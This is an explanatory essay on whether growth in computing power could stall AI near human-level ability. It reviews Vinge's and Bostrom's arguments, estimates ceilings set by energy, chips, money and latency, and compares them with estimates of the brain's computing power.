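# Would AI limited by hardware level off near human ability? Why forecasts that assume a ceiling are risky

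## The question and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved together with the computers that run it. Developers train a modern AI system by having a program adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the system performs well on examples, and training with more computation has tended to produce better systems. Chips have become faster and cheaper for decades, and companies have lately bought many more of them. This growth in computing power must eventually stop. AI may then level off too, and people may be inclined to assume that it will do so near human ability.

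Whether that picture is right depends on how capable AI is when growth in computing power ends. Growth might stop while AI is still well below human level, meaning less capable than a typical person on most mental tasks. People would then have useful tools that need supervision for anything unusual. It might stop when AI is near human level, so that an employer could give most desk work to either a machine or a person and get about the same result. Or it might stop too late to keep AI from rising well above human level. A government or company would prepare very differently for each of these futures, and it couldn't tell which to expect just from knowing that growth will end.

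### Measuring the growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so ten doublings, which multiply a quantity by 1,024, increase it by about three orders of magnitude.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A training run takes a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Physical compute is the work that the available chips can do. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. It is roughly the amount of work that methods from that date would have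 needed to reach the same performance.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a developer can put 10²⁶ FLOP into its largest training run this year, and that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both double every year. After five years each has grown 32-fold. The largest run now uses 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of physical compute, but its effective compute has grown 1,024-fold (32 × 32), to about 10²⁹ FLOP. If the supply of chips then stops growing, physical compute stays flat, but effective compute keeps doubling every year and reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP after another five years. This assumes that software research can keep its pace without new chips, which is not obvious.

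In this example, physical compute has reached a plateau, a long period with little or no growth. It may also have reached a ceiling, the highest value possible under some stated limit. That depends on whether the supply froze because of something temporary, such as a trade dispute, or something permanent, such as the speed of light.

The example still needs a mark for human level. The human requirement is the compute that developers would need to build a human-level system with the methods of a stated date. The same chip history can leave the developer above, at or below this requirement. If the requirement with this year's methods is 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer passes it in the second year and has a hundred times as much compute as it needs by the time of the freeze. If it is 10²⁹, the developer reaches it just as the freeze begins. If it is 10³⁵, the developer is still short by a factor of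 a million.

### Three claims about the end of growth

Someone who predicts that AI will level off may mean that growth must end some day, that it will end soon, or that it will end near human level. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Few people dispute that growth must end some day, at least for physical compute, since chips require matter and energy and the supply of both is limited. Enthusiasts accept this too. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea of a "technological singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the old ways of predicting the future fail. Replying to critics in 1998, he agreed that his version of the idea did not imply that anything becomes infinite.

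A forecaster who says that hardware growth will end soon needs evidence about chips, electricity and money to support the date. People have often got this date wrong. Vinge (2005), speaking at the USENIX computing conference, remarked that people had been announcing the end of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, for at least ten years. Those errors don't show that the next such forecast will be wrong. Vinge also told his audience not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and worked through futures in which hardware growth collapses, saturates or carries on.

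To claim that AI would level off near human ability, a forecaster needs an estimate of the hardware ceiling and an estimate of the hardware needed to match human ability, and the two must be close. Knowing that hardware growth must end provides neither estimate, and knowing when it will end provides, at best, the first.

Exponential growth never lasts, but that doesn't show that AI will level off near human ability. It is easy to conclude that AI will flatten out, and then that people will end up living with machines about as clever as themselves, without noticing that only the last step mentions human ability. Human ability seems to get into the conclusion only because it is the mark everyone is watching.

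### Stalls that leave AI short of human level

Early writing does describe ways progress could stall, though mostly of another kind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady trend in hardware. He also asked what people would see if no singularity were coming, and reported a disagreement about how much computing power the human brain has.

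Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held a workshop in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist on something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has. A minority felt that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed. Vinge wrote that if they were right, the machines of the time might be as many as ten orders of magnitude short. Three and ten orders of magnitude differ by a factor of ten million. If hardware power doubled every year, it would close the smaller gap in about ten years and the larger in about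 thirty-three.

Vinge thought that if the gap really was that large, there might never be a singularity, and hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s. This would happen without a physical limit, because keeping up the hardware trend required increasingly complex design work, and machines would fall too far short of the brain for people to automate it. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing on them would ever "wake up". Vinge expected people to see this as a golden age and also as an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted.

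Vinge argues for this mechanism but only asserts the date. He gives no calculation that leads from a gap of ten orders of magnitude to a stall in the early 2000s, and he doesn't show that chip design needs anything like a brain's worth of automation. The stall also didn't happen. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) noted that computing had reached petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and still seemed to be on Moravec's track.

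Three years before that, in the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge had also described a stall, but one caused by software. In this scenario, programmers never learn to exploit the hardware they have. Ambitious projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow the pace of improvement, and Moore's Law fails even if no physical barrier is in sight. Research on materials then stagnates, partly for lack of new computers to support it. Simple, regular structures such as data storage are the last to stop improving. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

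He offered this as a scenario to plan for, and told his listeners that he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The chain of causes is coherent, but he gave no evidence that it had begun.

Vinge had suggested in 1998 why software might fail so badly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list. In his answer to the philosopher Max More, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it was obvious all along that machines would never match people. The analyst's best candidate is "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware.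 This can be written as E = k log H, where E is the software's greatest possible effectiveness, H is the hardware's effectiveness and k is a constant. Every tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount to E, whether H goes from 10 to 100 or from one million to ten million, so exponential growth in H produces only linear growth in E.

Vinge said he did not claim this law as a true principle, and he called his own wording a "bungle" because it gave no hint of how to measure the effectiveness of software. Without a unit of effectiveness, nobody can say where human ability sits on the curve. A logarithm also has no ceiling, so such a law would slow progress but not stop it at any particular level.

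Vinge proposed a way to tell which future was coming, but warned that he was speculating even more freely than usual. If people went on building large systems by deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, a singularity was more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a change much like this second one in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are* (2015). He said that AI researchers had largely given up writing knowledge into programs by hand and now made algorithms that learn, often from raw data, much as an infant does.

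In all of Vinge's scenarios where progress stalls, AI stops short of human level. In the 1993 and 2007 versions, hardware also stagnates because machines or software disappoint. Neither version covers what AI would do if hardware stopped improving for some other reason.

### Whether AI would stop at the human mark

In 1993, Vinge said very little about whether AI would stop at human level. He wrote in a parenthesis, without giving an argument, that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards.

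The rest of Vinge's essay describes one route past human level, which is to run a human-equivalent mind faster. Vinge called such a mind, running a million times faster than a person's, "weakly superhuman", even if no single thought it had was beyond a person. He kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Running a mind faster requires spare computing power when the first human-level system arrives. Vinge expected there to be some, because he thought the software would take many false starts and self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That is a reasonable guess if hardware keeps improving. If it stops improving close to the level a human-equivalent mind requires, there may be no spare power, and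 this route is much more limited.

More came closest to defending a halt. As Vinge summarised his position in 1998, More found human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence a much more remote prospect. Vinge called this unusual because, in his experience, most people balked at human-level AI and had less trouble with the step after it. Hanson objected to the timetable. In a message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he complained that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years. Vinge had allowed that the transition might be slower, but Hanson did not think this was a substitute for analysis. His complaint applies equally to anyone who forecasts a long pause at human level, since that is also a claim about timing.

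Bostrom took the opposite view in his talk, saying that AI progress "doesn't stop at Humanville Station" and is likely to "swoosh right by". He suggested that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten far away at the other. On his own version of the line, AI starts at zero and may take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more still to reach that of the village idiot, but only a few moments after that to pass Witten.

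He had already given two arguments for this. The first was that the changes that turned an ape's mind into a physicist's must have been fairly minor. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, and only about 250,000 generations separate Witten and the ape Kanzi, who had mastered 200 symbols, from their last common ancestor. The second was that computers have physical advantages over brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres per second at most, but in a computer they can approach the speed of light. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

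These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a natural maximum, but they don't show how quickly machines would pass it. The speed of one transistor is a poor guide to how a whole computer compares with a brain, in which billions of neurons work at once. Physics may also permit machines that nobody can afford to build. Bostrom only asserts that AI would take a "few moments" to get from the village idiot to Witten. His claim assumes that whatever drove AI's progress as far as the village idiot would continue to drive it afterwards, which might not be true if hardware reached a ceiling.

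In the same talk, Bostrom reported a survey that asked leading AI experts for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would be 50 percent likely. He used a rather demanding definition, the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human, and the median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Haas (2015), in a summary with the same title for the Future of Life Institute, gave those years as the date for superintelligence, which shows how easily people confuse the two levels. The mistake matters very little if AI moves quickly past human level, but the two dates could be decades apart if computing power runs out near that level.

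## What could stop the growth of computing power

For about a decade, developers have roughly quadrupled the physical compute in their largest training runs every year. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute this to two trends. Chipmakers have multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades, and companies have multiplied their spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 each year. Together, these give annual growth of 3.75 times, or roughly four. Algorithms have also become more efficient, but that doesn't require new chips.

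The latest figures are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Each year, chip performance per dollar rises about 1.49-fold and the cost of a run rises 3.5-fold, which multiply to about 5.2. Growth in recent years is hard to measure because most of the data on the largest recent runs are informal guesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes this problem and cites a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for growth in 2022–2024.

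The total supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the chips manufacturers sell in a quarter now have about 2.5 times the total computing power of those they sold a year earlier. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest runs and by making those runs longer.

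Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips or the length of their training runs indefinitely. A model trained for years would be outdated by the time it was finished. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so this limit alone could slow growth noticeably. Growth would still continue if developers used more chips or better ones.

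Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow tenfold every 1.4 years.

### The energy of one operation

Computers use energy, and physics sets a minimum on how much they need to erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961:

E = kT ln 2

Here E is the energy for each erased bit, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. Erasure makes the computer more orderly, so its surroundings must become more disorderly by at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

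Present chips use far more energy than the minimum. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That comes to 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times the minimum for one bit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many small logical steps, most of which discard information. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses about 240,000 times as much. Epoch AI found in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would take about fifty years to close that 240,000-fold gap.

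Engineers will almost certainly run into trouble before chips reach Landauer's limit. A present-day chip represents bits as electric charge on transistors and wires, and the energy to change a bit is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the part holds for each volt) and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage would save three-quarters of the energy, but transistors that switch at a lower voltage also leak more current when they are off. At room temperature, the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 millivolts that engineers take off the switching threshold, so they can't lower the voltage very far before leakage wastes more energy than they save. They can still shrink the parts, shorten the wires and use fewer bits for each number, but only so far. The minimum energy this technology can reach in practice is therefore well above Landauer's limit, and it depends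 on details of design.

Landauer's limit gives an extreme upper bound for a training run. A site that draws 5 gigawatts (GW) for nine months uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules. At the H100's energy per operation, and ignoring cooling and idle time, that is enough for 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At Landauer's limit, assuming each operation erases 1,000 bits, the same energy would allow about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This second figure would be ten times higher if each operation erased 100 bits, and ten times lower if it erased 10,000. A larger power supply would raise it in proportion. Computing without erasing bits would avoid Landauer's limit and is possible in principle, but nobody has a practical machine that does it.

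### Moving the data

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but can fetch only 3 trillion bytes per second. It then has to perform more than 300 operations on each byte, or part of it will sit idle. If engineers make the arithmetic ten times faster and leave the memory alone, it has to perform more than 3,000. Some kinds of work, such as writing out an answer one word at a time for a single user, don't require that many operations per byte.

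Tim Dettmers, a professor of computer science who developed widely used methods for running AI models on less memory, treats this as the central problem in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI at human level. Dettmers argues that smaller transistors let chips do arithmetic with very few resources, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. The small memories inside a processor all use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because the data is farther away. Memory has also taken up a growing fraction of the chip. In Dettmers's view, a manufacturer could easily build a chip with a hundred times the arithmetic speed, but nothing could supply it with data fast enough.

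This limits useful speed but does not cap total FLOP at a fixed number. A developer whose chips sit idle 80 percent of the time can still train a larger model by buying more chips, though it also pays for the idle capacity.

Delay between chips is different, because buying more chips doesn't help. A developer trains a model in a long series of updates. In each one, a batch of examples passes through the model's layers in order, an error signal comes back through them in reverse, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers. No layer can start until the one before it has finished. Even with unlimited chips, every update therefore takes some minimum time t. A run of length T has room for at most T/t updates, and if each update involves W operations, then

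largest run = W × T/t.

If T is nine months and t is one second, for example, the developer can make about 24 million updates. The developer can raise W by putting more examples in each batch, so that more chips work in parallel. But beyond the "critical batch size", extra examples add very little, since they mostly lead to the same adjustments. A bigger model also raises W, but it needs more steps in sequence, so t grows too.

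Epoch AI estimated that this "latency wall" would cap training runs on 2024 equipment at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. A few months later, its paper *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) put the wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and gave a much lower figure, 2 × 10²⁸, for the point where moving data starts to hold training back. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point in about three years. The lower figure is only 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run, a gap that fivefold annual growth would close in a little over two years, so the problem should start to show fairly soon. Whether it becomes serious depends largely on the critical batch size. If much larger batches work, both figures rise. The speed of light sets a minimum delay, but much of the present delay comes from the equipment, so faster connections or a different network layout would also help.

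### Electric power

Epoch AI expected electricity to become the tightest limit this decade. Its example was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times the size of the run that produced Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,000 H100s for that model, with an installed power of 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. Power would grow more slowly than computation because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

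The United States had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so 6 GW is a small part of the national supply, but it is a lot for one site. Aluminium smelters, which are among the industrial sites that use the most power, use about 1 GW, and power stations above 3 GW have recently taken around five years to build. Epoch AI therefore thought that one campus might get between 1 and 5 GW by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer that linked data centres in several regions might get 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

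These ranges still look reasonable at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's total data-centre capacity, spread over many sites, rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. The largest single data centres are now approaching 1 GW, and sites of that size take about two years to build. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Lee expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so running the whole site for nine months would provide about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within the range for a single campus two years early.

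A developer willing to wait and pay for more electricity can use more compute. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, and that suppliers could use gas or solar to expand the power supply within three to five years of a decision to do so. So electricity limits how fast compute can grow, but it doesn't set a permanent maximum.

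Local opposition could also slow the construction of data centres. In early November 2026, American voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Just before the vote, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged construction for 2027 largely safe and 2028 less secure, with a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest single risk. Opposition on this scale could delay the largest American projects by years, but it would cap computing power only if it succeeded nearly everywhere, including in countries whose governments badly want data centres.

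### Making chips and memory

Analysts often count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply about 100 million of these for a single training run, even after setting aside chips for other companies and for serving customers. That would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The uncertainty range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

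A hundred million H100-equivalents is about five times the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But if the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from there, it would reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029, and the run would use about an eighth of it. Output was still rising quickly in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the AI chips it shipped for Google, to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count.

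The parts around the processors hold up production more than the processors themselves do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor). Epoch AI had named the same two in 2024, and its figure of 100 million chips relied on manufacturers' plans to expand. If they expand more slowly than planned, a memory shortage could delay the largest training runs, but more factories would relieve it.

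### Money

A developer can respond to almost every problem described so far by spending more, so growth in computing power depends heavily on how long spending can keep rising. Epoch AI put total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of world output. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total because they started with a small share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in use at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

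If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the industry would need to multiply its spending by about 2.7 (4/1.5) every year to keep quadrupling computing power after that point. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the present world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

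Spending hasn't slowed yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, as Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work*. But a company can't keep multiplying its spending like this for long. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a group of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credits the main advances of the past five years to growth in computing and data. It finds that developers are already running short of good new data and that compute for the leading models costs too much, as Constantin reports. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also warns that investment in chips and data centres has outgrown earlier booms while AI "is not yet paying its way".

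That is a judgement about value for money, and the people paying for the chips evidently disagree for now. If the panel is right, investors will eventually stop increasing their spending, but we can't infer from this how large the largest training run will be by then.

By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips bought on average about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10¹¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that price, a developer with $200 billion worth of chips running at 30 percent of their top speed for nine months could do about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With $1 trillion worth, it could do about 1.2 × 10³⁰. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost about $200 billion if trends continued.

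If spending levelled off, computing power would keep growing, because companies would still buy as many dollars' worth of chips each year as before, and each year's chips would be better than the last. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, the compute a fixed budget buys would grow tenfold in about 5.7 years, which is four times slower than fivefold annual growth. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly estimates that training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Six years of progress at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25. Growth would stop completely only if chips also stopped improving, and even then the world's stock of chips would keep growing until companies were retiring old ones as fast as they bought new ones.

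### Whether chips have stopped improving

Dettmers thinks that chips have more or less reached that point. He argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, hit their best performance for the money around 2018, and that manufacturers have since kept up the appearance of progress with features they can add only once. They added circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI models, then high-bandwidth memory, and moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit ones, which leaves little room to shorten them further. His own research on number formats suggests that chipmakers have already found the best ones, so any further change would trade speed against memory.

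Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could get those resources at a roughly constant price. Without better GPUs, they must pay exponentially more. Dettmers expects gains from better design of whole racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, and says scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years".

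Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the company Together AI, answered within days. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that developers are far from fully using the chips they have. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and systems that serve users often use less than 10 percent. Better software could recover some of the rest, and training with 4-bit numbers would add more. Fu also pointed out that the models people were using in 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters, with 100,000 or more chips, could produce.

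Fu's argument leaves room for only limited growth. Going from 20 percent of theoretical speed to 100 percent would multiply training compute by five, and no real system reaches 100. Nvidia reports in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that training Llama 3.1 405B with 4-bit numbers is 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit ones. Together these give at most a factor of about ten, which developers would use up in less than a year and a half at the recent rate of growth. Dettmers also lists shorter numbers among the things that can happen only once. Fu's argument is a good reason not to expect growth to stop in 2026, but it is much weaker for 2030.

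The claim about 2018 fares worse. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Its measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as much work on numbers half as long gets no credit for it. This removes the trick that Dettmers complains about most. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has some 200 times its performance, so it does about 37 times as much for the money. (That comparison does include the specialised matrix circuits, which the P100 lacked.)

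Dettmers could fairly reply that the 49 percent comes mostly from one jump. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the next generation may not bring a similar gain. Epoch AI also used the top speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and Dettmers argues that memory keeps chips from reaching those speeds. GPUs kept improving after 2018, but they may still stop soon.

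Scaling continued in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that 400,000 more would come online next, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips would do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, nearly twice as much as Grok 4's run. Dettmers had found the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and wrote that those of 2026 and 2027 had better be larger. Astra set a new record on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, though better training methods surely contributed.

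This is what Fu said would happen once models caught up with the hardware. Companies may also be getting more out of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, though more efficient models could explain that just as well as better use of the hardware. Dettmers's two years run until December 2027, and a chip generation that brought no real gain in performance for the money would be strong evidence for the forecast.

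### How far apart the ceilings are

The ceilings for power, chips and delay in the table below are Epoch AI's estimates from 2024, mostly of what would be possible by 2030. The ceilings for money and Landauer's limit follow from the assumptions above. Memory bandwidth has no row because a shortage of it wastes chip capacity but doesn't limit the number of chips.

A developer has to stay under all of these ceilings, so the lowest one limits the size of a training run. For 2030 that is probably electric power, and Epoch AI's best guess for the largest feasible run was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest runs quadruple in size each year, starting from Grok 4's in mid-2025, they will reach about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030.

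The level at which growth ends is much less certain. Given time, companies can build more power stations and factories, which raises the ceiling towards the limits further down the table. How far it rises depends on how much people are willing to pay and for how long. The engineering and economic ceilings span four orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10³² FLOP. Including Landauer's limit widens the span to between seven and eight orders of magnitude.

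| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 to 2.8 | Linking several sites |
| Power across several regions, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 3.6 | New power stations, in three to five years |
| Chip and memory production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 4.0 | New factories |
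| Money, $200 billion to $1 trillion of chips at 2025 prices | 2.5 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2.7 to 3.4 | Cheaper chips or larger budgets |
| Delay between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3.8 to 5.3 | Larger batches, faster connections |
| Landauer's limit, 5 GW for nine months | 4 × 10³³ to 4 × 10³⁵ | 6.9 to 8.9 | More power, or computing without erasing bits |

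## How much computing power human-level ability needs

A ceiling of 10³⁰ FLOP could be far more than developers need to build a human-level system, or far too little. To find out, researchers have mostly started from the human brain, because it is the only thing we know has human-level ability. They estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do a brain's work, and then how much computation it would take to train a system that runs at that speed. Both steps involve a good deal of guessing, the second much more than the first.

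### The speed of a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each marking an edge or some motion in one patch of the image, and it renews them about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion. Matching the retina therefore takes

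1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

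The multiplier is also debatable. By Moravec's own count, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neuron count instead of size would have given him 10¹² instructions per second.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted connections instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Bostrom assumed that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second and that each signal contains about 5 bits:

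10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate each other's work. Moravec had assumed that an efficient program could replace a block of a thousand neurons, whereas Bostrom's figure is for simulating every neuron separately.

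The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and gave the most weight to a method like Bostrom's. The companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the calculation. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith and Bostrom disagree mainly about how often neurons fire. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's calculation gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

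Carlsmith also re-examined the retina, which does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, for example, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output better than simpler models need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain could need anywhere from 1,000 to a million times as much computing power as the retina, depending on whether one compares them by neurons, synapses, volume or energy use. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith treated this as evidence that the main range is too low, but only weak evidence, because the networks may use many more operations than the task requires.

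Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, puts an upper bound on how much computation the brain can do. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more than that many operations a second.

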